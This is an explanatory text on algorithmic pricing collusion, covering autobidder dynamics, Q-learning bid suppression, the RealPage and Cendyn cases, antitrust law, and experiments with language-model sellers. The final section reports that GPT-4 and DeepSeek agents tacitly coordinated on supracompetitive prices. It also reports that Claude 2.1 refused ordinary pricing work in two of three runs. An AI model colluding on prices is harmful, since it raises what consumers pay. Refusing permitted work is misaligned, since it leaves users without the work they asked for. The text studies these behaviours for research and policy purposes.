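This result concerns the hardest possible markets, and a platform may do much better in ordinary ones. In the markets used for the proof, it is easy to find some stable outcome but hard to find a good one. The result is also weaker when the platform has information about values. If its minimum prices are always at least 80% of the true values, the proof rules out only methods that guarantee an outcome within a factor of about 1.11 of the best, instead of a factor of 2.

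### Bids that never settle

So far we have assumed that the agents reach a stable outcome, but bids in search auctions were moving in cycles long before modern autobidders. In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2007), Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky studied bids from 2002 and 2003 on Overture, an early search-advertising company that used first-price auctions. They found a sawtooth pattern in which bids climbed in small steps, dropped sharply and began climbing again.

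In an invented example, a click is worth 80 cents to one advertiser and 60 cents to another. The top slot brings 100 clicks, the next brings 50, and the minimum bid is 10 cents. The two advertisers outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price reaches 35 cents. At 35 cents, the second advertiser would make the same $25 profit from the top slot as from the lower slot at 10 cents, so it soon cuts its bid to 10 cents. The first advertiser now needs to bid only 11 cents to keep the top slot, so it cuts its bid too, and they start outbidding each other again.

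When each advertiser pays the next bid below its own, a winner has no reason to cut its bid in this way. With autobidders, however, first-price auctions can be more stable. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that require a return of 1 and bid m times their values. Each agent adjusts m at a rate equal to the value it wins minus what it pays.

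In a first-price auction, an agent with multiplier m pays m times the value it wins, so the difference between value and payment is (1 − m) times that value. The agent raises m when it is below 1 and lowers it when it is above 1, so it ends up bidding its true values whatever its rivals do. In a second-price auction, an agent's payment depends on its rivals' multipliers, so a change by one agent can spread to the others. Two agents always settle in this model if their bids stay bounded and each ad is a tiny part of the market, though where they settle can depend on where they started. With three agents, the multipliers may never settle, as in this example.

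| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana's agent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to Ben's agent | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to Cara's agent | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each ad normally goes to the agent that values it at 2, at a price set by the one that values it at 1. If Ana's agent raises its bids, Ben's agent pays more for ad 2 and lowers its bids. That makes ad 3 cheaper for Cara's agent, which raises its bids and makes ad 1 more expensive for Ana's agent. Ana's agent then lowers its bids, which sets off the opposite changes in the same order.

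When Paes Leme and colleagues simulated this market with values scattered around those in the table, the bids ended up cycling permanently. Bids also cycled in rings of five agents. In rings of four, they settled into a pattern of alternating high and low bidders, which is impossible with an odd number of agents. In a more complicated market made of linked rings, the cycling stopped once the winner's own bid counted for about 15% of the price and the runner-up's for 85%.

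*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* goes further and shows that autobidders can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in starting bids grows until prediction becomes impossible. One of its examples needs only two agents and two ads. Each agent values its preferred ad at 2 and the other at 1, and both start with the same multiplier. After each round they change m to

m × e^(s × (2 − m)),

where s sets the size of the adjustment. If s is below 1, the multiplier can settle at 2. At s ≈ 1.10, it can alternate between 1 and 3 forever, and at 1.5 it moves irregularly.

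A developer could stop the chaos in this example by using smaller adjustments or never letting m fall below 1. The paper also builds larger markets in which chaos doesn't depend on the size of the adjustments. It proves that autobidders can closely imitate a wide range of systems, including an electronic circuit known to be chaotic. It gives numerical evidence, but not a proof, that the imitation of this circuit is also chaotic.

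Unstable bids don't always reduce welfare or revenue. In the two-agent example, average liquid welfare and revenue were the same in the chaotic case as in the stable one. In another example, with one agent and minimum prices, both fell well below their stable level. Aggarwal and colleagues report that some common learning methods guarantee at least half the best possible liquid welfare, even if the bids never settle.

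These models hold the ads and their values fixed and give agents perfect predictions, so the agents themselves cause all the movement. Real traffic changes by the hour, so such cycles would be hard to spot. Neither paper looks for them in ad data.

### Learning to bid low

When learning agents settle on bids below the competitive level, whoever sells the ad space earns less. This bid suppression is the buyers' counterpart of high prices among sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2022) simulated repeated auctions between Q-learning bidders. The agents often settled on bids well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

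Suppose an item is worth $1 to each of two agents and one of them bids 30 cents. In a first-price auction with 5-cent steps, the other agent's best bid is 35 cents, since a bid of 80 cents would also win but cost 45 cents more. After a period of random experiments, the agents therefore tend to return to bids just above each other's, which can be low. In a second-price auction, a bid of 80 cents wins and still costs only 30 cents, so the higher bidder has no incentive to bid less.

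Better feedback made the first-price auctions more competitive. When Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, it began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. An agent that bid 30 cents and lost can then work out what a bid of 35 cents would have earned. Learning from untried actions in this way also reduced mistaken high prices in some of the pricing simulations.

Information about rivals can also have the opposite effect. When Zhao and Berman let simulated sellers base their next move on each other's previous bids, the outcome moved slightly closer to full collusion. The sellers could respond to each other, but they still learned only from the bids they had made.

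The advantage of second-price auctions also depends on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan's regret-minimizing agents paid too little in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones. Simulations with one kind of learner are therefore a weak basis for choosing an auction format. Both studies use bidders that maximize profit, so neither directly predicts what value maximizers with return targets would do.

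### When rivals share an agency

Bids can also fall because competing advertisers hire the same agency. Suppose two of an agency's clients bid $5 and $4 a click and hold the top two search slots, while an outside advertiser bids $1 and holds the third. Each advertiser pays the next bid below its own, so the top client pays $4. If the agency cuts the second client's bid to $1.01, the top client pays $1.01 and the ads stay in the same order.

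*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Francesco Decarolis, Maris Goldmanis and Antonio Penta, 2020) analyzes this problem by comparing the generalized second-price auction in the example with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from the others. Economists have long known that groups of bidders can manipulate the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, but it still did better than the generalized second-price auction on both revenue and efficiency when advertisers shared an agency.

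In *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021), Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti looked for the effect in data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. When agencies merge or buy each other, competing advertisers can end up sharing an agency for reasons that have little to do with any one keyword, so the researchers used these deals to separate the effect of shared agencies from other changes in demand. They estimate that the average increase in concentration from these deals cut Google's revenue by about 11%.

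This is stronger evidence about real markets than the Q-learning simulations provide, but it doesn't show that separate programs learned to cooperate, because the agency acts for both clients and can deliberately lower their bids. Advertisers and their agencies gain at the platform's expense, which is the reverse of the conflict of interest that arises when the platform runs the autobidder.

The effects are different for value maximizers because their agents spend what they save. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple arrangement in which only the group member with the highest value for an ad bids. The group saves money whenever its second-highest member would otherwise have raised the price. It can lose money if the remaining bidder bids above its own value and beats an outsider who values the ad more. If the expected saving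 is at least as large as this potential loss, the arrangement helps every member meet its return target.

In one example, the group has four members, and their values and the outside bid are all spread evenly between $0 and $1. The highest of the four values averages 80 cents, and the outside bid averages 50. The group can win almost every auction by bidding high enough, paying about 50 cents on average and earning well above a required return of 1. If the members competed, their agents would raise bids until the average price was close to 80 cents. Coordination therefore costs the platform about 30 cents per ad in this example. The outsider loses the auction even when it values the ad more than any member does.

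Guan and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a common family of learning algorithms wins at least as much total value with this arrangement as without it. When members' values follow different patterns, they prove a gain only for the group as a whole, and under somewhat stronger conditions. An agency might then have trouble keeping a client whose agent was often told not to bid.

### Sellers that choose prices and bids together

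Sellers whose software sets both prices and ad bids all want higher prices and lower advertising costs, so if their programs learn to coordinate, shoppers could end up better or worse off. Zhao and Berman simulated such sellers, using the same costs and product quality as the 2020 pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers compete for one sponsored slot at the top of a search page. Some shoppers look only at that slot, while the rest compare both products.

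Suppose every shopper looks only at the sponsored product. If both sellers bid nothing and chance decides who gets the slot, the model gives a price of about $1.80. If they compete fully for the slot, they bid about 23 cents a click. With two clicks needed per sale and some randomness in the auction, advertising adds roughly 68 cents to the cost of each sale, and the price rises to about $2.10. Two sellers that colluded on everything would charge less than two that competed, because they would not spend money bidding against each other for the slot.

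When every shopper compares both products, the ad slot is worthless and only the usual incentive to raise prices remains. Zhao and Berman prove that, for some intermediate share of shoppers who compare, the fully collusive price is lower than the competitive one.

That proof concerns perfect collusion, so they used simulations to see how close learning programs would come to it. In each round, each Q-learning seller chose one of 15 prices and one of 10 bids. It remembered both sellers' last prices but only its own last bid, which is realistic because rivals' bids are usually private. Each seller's table had 337,500 cells, 100 times as many as in the 2020 experiment.

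When all shoppers compared both products, the programs charged about $1.70, above the competitive price of $1.47. As more shoppers looked only at the sponsored slot, the programs' bids fell further below the competitive level, and eventually their prices did too. Profits were then 30% to 40% of the way from the competitive level to full collusion, down from about 80% when everyone compared products. The pattern was similar when each seller used separate programs for pricing and bidding.

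Zhao and Berman expect the result to apply to other learning algorithms because those algorithms should also set prices between the competitive and collusive levels. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. Programs that learned to coordinate on prices but not on bids could leave shoppers worse off.

The platform loses ad revenue but earns commission on additional sales, and it can raise its commission rate to recover some of the loss. Raising the minimum bid worked badly in the simulation because the programs settled just below it. But the model assumes that when no bid meets the minimum, the platform gives the top slot to one of the sellers at random, for free. The programs might respond differently if the platform gave the slot to another product or removed it.

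### What the Amazon data can show

To look for this effect in a real market, Zhao and Berman collected Amazon search results for 2,382 popular keywords from April 2024 to April 2025, repeating each search every three hours. They used changes in products' positions and sales to estimate how far down the page shoppers look. Since they couldn't see which sellers used algorithms, they counted a product as algorithmically priced if its price moved closely enough with the average price in its market. About 31% of products met this test.

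They then grouped the keywords by whether search costs and algorithm use were high or low. High search costs mean that shoppers stop looking early. Their simplest regression gives these average prices.

| | Low algorithm use | High algorithm use |
|---|---|---|
| Low search costs | $30.45 | $32.95 |
| High search costs | $93.81 | $73.90 |

More algorithm use is associated with prices that are about $20 lower where search costs are high and slightly higher where search costs are low. The theory predicts this pattern, which remains after adjusting for product category.

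Zhao and Berman describe the evidence as correlational. The adjusted comparison still mixes very different products, since a stapler and a desk chair can both be office products. Shared costs or a site-wide sale can also make prices move together without any algorithm. The regressions explain prices, not bids, so they don't test whether sellers using algorithms spent less on ads.

The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. A fall from $93.81 to $73.90 is 21%, but in the simulated market even perfect collusion lowers prices by only about 14% when everyone looks only at the sponsored slot. The simulation's settings weren't chosen to match Amazon, so the two figures needn't agree, but some of the gap probably comes from differences between the products. The data are consistent with lower bids leading to lower prices, but they are weak evidence of it.

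When programs coordinate on prices, shoppers pay more, while coordination on bids reduces the income of whoever sells the ad space, including news sites and other publishers on the open web. Advertisers pass the savings from lower bids on to shoppers only if they treat advertising as a cost of each sale. An autobidder with a fixed daily budget would buy more clicks at the lower bids and still spend the whole budget, so the advertiser would have little reason to cut its prices.

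## When pricing software amounts to an agreement between rivals

In the United States, whether high prices are illegal depends mainly on how they came about. A seller may charge whatever buyers will pay, and may watch its rivals and match their prices, but rivals may not agree on prices. If people agree on prices first and use software to carry out the deal, that is clearly illegal. The law is unsettled when rivals who have never spoken hand their pricing to the same vendor. It hardly covers cases where each rival runs its own learning program and prices still end up high.

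### Poster sellers who agreed first

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged David Topkins, a former executive of an online art seller, with fixing the prices of posters on Amazon Marketplace. According to the Justice Department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, Topkins and other sellers agreed on prices, adopted particular pricing algorithms, and wrote code that made their software set prices as agreed. The scheme ran from about September 2013 to January 2014. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. Trod, a British poster seller, later pleaded guilty too, as PYMNTS reported.

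The law firm Cadwalader notes that the sellers used commercially available software that sets prices by rules the seller chooses. Such software can make a cartel easier to run. In the humidifier example, two repricers that undercut each other drive the price down to their floors. If both owners set their repricers to ignore the other's price, the undercutting stops and neither has to update prices by hand to keep the deal. But people still have to make the deal, and prosecutors must prove the same agreement as if the sellers had typed in every price. The code may help prosecutors by providing a record of what the sellers decided.

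### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's proposed settlement with the company, describes how its products AI Revenue Management and YieldStar worked. Both used rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the software that landlords use to run their buildings. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a unit, and two others predicted whether current tenants would renew. The product used these predictions to estimate supply and demand at a building and recommend rents.

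A landlord working alone knows its own vacancies and can look up advertised rents. RealPage also had competing landlords' private data, which it used to train its models and calculate recommendations. Pooling data this way can weaken competition. A landlord may cut rents to fill its units if it fears that the building across the street has many empty ones. It has less reason to do so if its software has data showing that the other building is nearly full. The data could also show that a rival is struggling and lead the software to recommend a cut, so pooling doesn't raise every recommended rent.

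Other features favored increases. Prosecutors alleged that RealPage used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, but enforced only the floor. Suppose a hypothetical floor is $1,900 and the ceiling is $2,100, and the model calculates $1,840 one week and $2,160 another, for an average of $2,000. The software would raise the lower figure to $1,900 and could leave the higher one alone, which would bring the average to $2,030.

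The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. It alleged that the companies had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and to use software that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for rent-setting software, arguing that rivals without a similar pool of private data couldn't compete. The price-alignment claim rested on each landlord's agreement with RealPage and on evidence that landlords knew what the software was designed to do. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that landlords had met secretly to set rents, though they alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage hosted.

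### What the settlement changes

The government filed the proposed settlement in November 2025, and RealPage agreed to follow it while the court reviewed it.

| Practice | Main term of the settlement |
|---|---|
| Using rivals' private data to calculate a rent | Only the owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on private data | Only data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
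| Modeling local differences with private data | Nothing narrower than a state in existing models, or than the whole country in new ones |
| Enforcing the floor but not the ceiling | The same percentage of leeway in both directions, set by the landlord |
| Collecting rivals' private data through surveys | No new surveys |
| Discussing pricing strategies at RealPage meetings | Banned |

RealPage also can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, and the agreement lasts seven years unless the government ends it after four. The settlement includes no monetary penalty, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*. RealPage maintains that its data historically pushed rents down, and its lawyer said the deal would "bless" the legality of its products, according to The Real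 Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025).

Most of these terms restrict data, but landlords can set similar prices without sharing data. In the earlier simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai, two copies of the same program settled on high prices because they always tried the same price at the same time. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the government how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The terms on floors, ceilings and landlords' own settings partly address this, but landlords can still use the same software.

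A later settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, goes further. Under the terms described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge can't agree with a competing manager to use a particular product, and it can't use an outside product trained on other companies' data. The second restriction seems to rule out software that RealPage may still sell to other landlords.

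Renters sued separately, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies denied wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). A group of states is still pursuing its own claims against RealPage.

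### Coordination or better forecasting

The settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting it. Coordination could explain the increase, but so could a booming local market or rents that had been too low before.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tried to separate these explanations in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They identified which US property managers had adopted pricing software and combined this with data on apartments from 2005 to 2019. Managers with the software raised rents more than others in booms and cut them more in downturns, as we would expect if it improved their forecasts. But rents were also higher where more of the local market used the software, which better forecasting alone doesn't explain so easily.

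They then modeled demand for apartments and calculated rents under two assumptions: that each landlord maximized its own profit, or that all users of the software maximized their joint profit. The second assumption fitted the data better. They estimated that joint profit maximization raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a related model and estimated an increase of $70 a month.

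This is evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence than the German gasoline study provides. The estimate depends on having the right model of what tenants want, and landlords may adopt the software in places where rents are about to rise for other reasons. The estimate also can't show whether pooled data, the floors or something else kept rents up. Even if better forecasting were the whole explanation, tenants wouldn't necessarily benefit. A landlord that learns it has been undercharging will raise the rent, possibly leaving more apartments empty, without coordinating with anyone.

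### One vendor, two appeals rulings

Courts have disagreed about hotels that used software from the same vendor, Cendyn. Guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had licensed a Cendyn program that recommends room rates. The case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Bea (2025) wrote for the court that the hotels' buying the same software wasn't enough to support the guests' claim, even if higher prices followed. The guests had to show that the license agreements themselves restrained competition between hotels. The hotels had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and about 2014, and could reject its recommendations. They gave Cendyn private data, but the guests hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another.

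Those guests had first made a broader claim, that the hotels had agreed with one another to follow the software. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, each hotel's contract with the vendor is a spoke, and the agreement between the hotels is the rim. The guests dropped this claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit never ruled on it.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled on a price-fixing case over hotel pricing software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels alleged that Cendyn's software processed each hotel's private data "along with" its competitors'. They said the hotels accepted the software's price recommendations 90% of the time and had stopped using cheap rooms to attract gamblers. The court found these claims sufficient for the case to continue. It was the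 first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing case past this stage, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they concern different claims and different allegations about data. But there was disagreement over what the plaintiffs had alleged about data. The trial judge in the Atlantic City case had read the complaint as not alleging pooled data at all (Holland & Knight, 2026). Neither ruling establishes what Cendyn's software did, since judges at this stage assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true.

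A June 2026 suit raises the same issue for gasoline. Consumers accuse Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven, Albertsons and other fuel retailers of violating California law by handing confidential data and pricing decisions to the software company Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. If Kalibrate used one retailer's private data to price another's fuel, the case will resemble RealPage more than Gibson. Kalibrate's records could also show which competing stations shared a vendor and how its software set their prices, which the German researchers could not find out.

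### Programs that learn on their own

If each seller trains its own program on public prices, there is no vendor to serve as a hub. The legal argument that such sellers aren't liable has three premises:

1. Liability for price fixing requires an agreement.
2. An agreement requires some meeting of minds.
3. Programs that learn independently have no meeting of minds, and neither do the firms that run them.

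Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, supports the first premise because it covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, and a single firm can break the law by monopolizing a market.

The second premise comes from the courts. The Third Circuit looks for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Similar prices aren't enough, because each seller may have chosen its price independently. Plaintiffs without direct proof of an agreement must add other evidence, such as a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

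These tests work poorly for learning programs. In the two-seller example, the risk of a price war can make 6 the better choice for a seller without any contact between the two, yet charging 6 looks like conduct against the seller's interest because 4.50 would earn more that day. Managers may lawfully engage in this kind of tacit collusion too. A manager who knows the software has learned to do this still hasn't agreed to anything with a rival.

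Joseph Harrington, an economist, accepts that this is the law but argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that it should change. Courts look for communication because they can't observe a manager's plan to punish price cuts. Investigators can, however, examine a program's code or test how it responds to a rival's price cut. Harrington proposes banning programs that support high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. Punishment is hard to tell from competition, though, since an honest competitor also cuts its price when a rival does. Such a ban would also miss high prices that don't depend on threats.

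In *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements* (2019), the legal scholar Michal Gal questions the third premise. She argues that people choose the programs, and some of their choices may be evidence of an agreement. A firm might make its pricing rule easy for rivals to read, make the rule hard to change, or use the same algorithm as its rivals even though a better one is available. The objection is good when a firm has done such things, but it doesn't apply to two firms that each bought the best software they could find and kept its workings secret.

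In *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion* (2017), Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguish four roles for software. Software can carry out a human agreement, act as a hub between rivals, respond to rivals in a predictable way that its owner chose, or learn a strategy that nobody chose. They argue that agreement and intent become weaker grounds for the law to rely on from the first role to the last. For predictable software, they suggest that enforcers could treat deploying it as an unfair practice if the owner meant to dampen competition. This would cover some conduct that Section 1 does not, but an owner whose software learned its own strategy may have had no such intent.

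### The case against banning unilateral pricing

The oldest objection to such bans is that it is hard to say what a court should order the seller to do. A court could order Topkins to stop making deals with rivals. But if a seller's program has independently learned to charge 6, the court would have to order the seller either to ignore its rivals, which would make it a worse competitor, or to charge a lower price, which the court would have to calculate and keep updating. Courts have long given this reason for leaving tacit collusion alone.

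Gardner and Londoño (2026) add in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that firms must track rivals' prices to compete and that pricing software helps small firms enter markets. They say simulated collusion depends on few sellers and little entry, and they prefer removing barriers to entry over new rules. The 2020 experiment supports their point about entry, but they address only simulations, not the higher margins at German gas stations. Barriers to entry are also hard to remove on a street with room for only two gas stations.

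Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that if regulators punish a particular program, its developer can release a slightly changed copy. They add that it may be nearly impossible to prove whether an AI agent intended to coordinate or found a profitable pattern by chance. Making the firm liable would solve the first problem, but intent would still be hard to prove, and the firm could be penalized for behavior it neither wanted nor understood.

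### Auditing missed profits

The audit for missed profits described earlier avoids the question of intent by looking only at a seller's results. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang introduced it in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). They call the missed profit "regret" and calculate it as if rivals' prices had stayed the same. A seller passes if its regret is close to zero for every price it used. If the two sellers in the running example both charge 6, each misses 4.50 of profit a round and fails.

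The audit uses only the seller's own records, without the source code or the rivals' records. A seller knows how many units it sold at the price it charged, but not how many it would have sold at a different price. The software must therefore vary its prices at random and record each price's probability. If it charges 4.50 in 1% of rounds, the auditor gives each of those rounds 100 times its ordinary weight to estimate what the seller would have earned by always charging 4.50.

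This takes a lot of data. Over 10,000 rounds, the seller would try 4.50 only about 100 times. A building with 200 apartments on one-year leases signs about 200 leases a year, so a rent with a 1% chance would come up about twice a year. The audit therefore suits an online shop with thousands of sales much better than a landlord. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, the follow-up, drops the requirement that sellers keep trying every price and tests the largest regret that fits the available data.

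A seller can also cheat by overstating its costs. In the running example, the true cost is zero, and the table shows the cost per unit a seller would have to claim to make each price look competitive.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit each misses per round | Cost per unit that would justify the price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 3 |

Two sellers charging the monopoly price would both pass if the auditor believed each unit cost them 3. The follow-up paper suggests limiting claimed costs to a reasonable range for the industry, but a wide range would still allow high prices.

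The audit could also miss mild price increases by honest sellers. In the earlier example, the sellers charge about 4.07 and 4.29 when the fast one always picks its most profitable reply to the slow one. The fast seller has no regret, and the slow one misses out on only about 0.4% of its profit, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise. Since poor software alone can make a seller fail the audit, a failure would work better as a reason to investigate than as proof of an offense, unless lawmakers decided to hold firms responsible for missed profits of this kind.

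### The law in December 2026

Federal cases still rest mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, but some states have added rules for pricing software. California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes suits under the state's antitrust law easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Using a shared repricer remains legal if there is no conspiracy or coercion.

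New York's law, which took effect on December 15, 2025, covers only residential rents but is stricter. It applies to software that collects rent or occupancy data from two or more owners or managers, analyzes the data with an algorithm, and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on these recommendations breaks the law, even without an agreement with another landlord. Because the law covers past as well as current data, it could apply to software that the federal settlement allows RealPage to train on old leases. In November 2025, RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

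European Union law bans both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. In the 2016 Eturas case, the operator of a shared booking system sent travel agencies a message saying it was capping their online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that judges could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had objected or otherwise distanced themselves. An American court might require more evidence linking the agencies to one another.

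The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a firm's control, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming its software. But firms in the EU may adapt independently to what their rivals do. Two sellers whose programs learned to charge high prices from public data, with no contact or shared vendor, would probably not be liable for a concerted practice there either.

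## Language models as price setters in controlled experiments

A seller can now describe its business to a language model and ask for a price, without first training pricing software in its own market. A Q-learning algorithm needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how customers and rivals behave. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so it can predict before its first sale that lower prices usually sell more units. Its training text probably also included discussions of price wars. The seller gives the model a goal in words, such as maximizing long-run profit, instead of entering a discount factor.

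Software that reached high prices within a few hundred rounds would be much less open to the objection raised against Q-learning sellers, that they learn their threats too late for firms to profit.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. In that market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In each of 300 rounds, each seller's model received its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous round, since it had no other memory. Fish and colleagues didn't give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program, and the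 two models couldn't exchange messages.

The experiments used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the most profitable price when it had no rival. Claude 2.1 ended two of its three runs by refusing to set prices, and one refusal included the objection that its advice might take advantage of consumers.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore. The profit version also told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting version allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69 and the profit gain index was about 0.55. The profit version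 produced higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. At one price change an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, compared with 97 years for the Q-learning sellers.

The sentence about undercutting gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price would typically sell more, the model answered yes 20 times out of 20 with each version of the prompt.

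Fish and colleagues wrote a third version to bring prices down. They took the undercutting version and added that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, less patient sellers find high prices harder to sustain, and this held for the Q-learning sellers. But the language models' average price changed by less than a cent, and their plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. An owner therefore can't assume that adding such a sentence works like lowering the discount factor.

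When one seller had the profit version and the other the undercutting version, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting version charged less and earned more. In first-price auctions, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

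In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The average price was 1.79, so the effect persisted after two years of progress. But the profit gain index was only about 0.43. It would have been about 0.89 if both sellers had held their prices at 1.79, so in some runs they must have charged different prices or overshot the monopoly price.

### Fear of price wars

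To find out why GPT-4 kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the plans it had written. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The profit version of the prompt produced more of these sentences.

To test whether these sentences influenced prices, the researchers reset the runs to early rounds, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. Its prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore affect prices, although 4 cents is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

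In practice, the rivals punished price cuts only mildly. With the profit version, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other lowered its own by an average of about 1 cent in the next round, and about half of that reduction carried over to the round after. If both sellers were charging 1.79 and earning 32.5 a round, a one-round cut of 10 cents would earn the undercutter an extra 2.7, and a response of this size would later cost it only about 1.1.

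On these averages, undercutting would have been profitable. Rivals may have responded more harshly to bigger cuts than the averages show, and the averages come from ordinary price movements, unlike the forced price cuts in the 2020 experiment. Still, these sellers may have avoided undercutting because they expected a punishment that their rival would barely have carried out. Whether that counts as tacit collusion depends on whether the punishment has to be real or only expected.

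### Sellers with different goals and data

Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same demand formula to study sellers that differ. Their main model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

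| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both interested only in current profit | 1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one interested only in current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |

Prices are lower when the sellers differ in patience, because the threat of a future price war does not deter a seller that considers only today's profit. In one typical run, the impatient seller settled near 1.60. The patient one stayed near 1.65 because it could not get its rival to charge more and saw no gain in starting a price war.

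Unequal data should matter because a seller that can't see prices can't punish a cut. In the earlier two-seller example, the threat of permanent low prices works if a seller values a dollar in the next round at 53 cents or more. If the rival notices only half of all cuts, the minimum rises to 69 cents. In the typical run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without data stayed at 1.60. The other seller tried higher prices, got no response, and settled at 1.55 to take some of that seller's customers.

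Keppo and colleagues see this as support for restricting data sharing, as in the RealPage case. The support is indirect, because the researchers hid a rival's posted prices, which many sellers can look up, whereas RealPage pooled private data.

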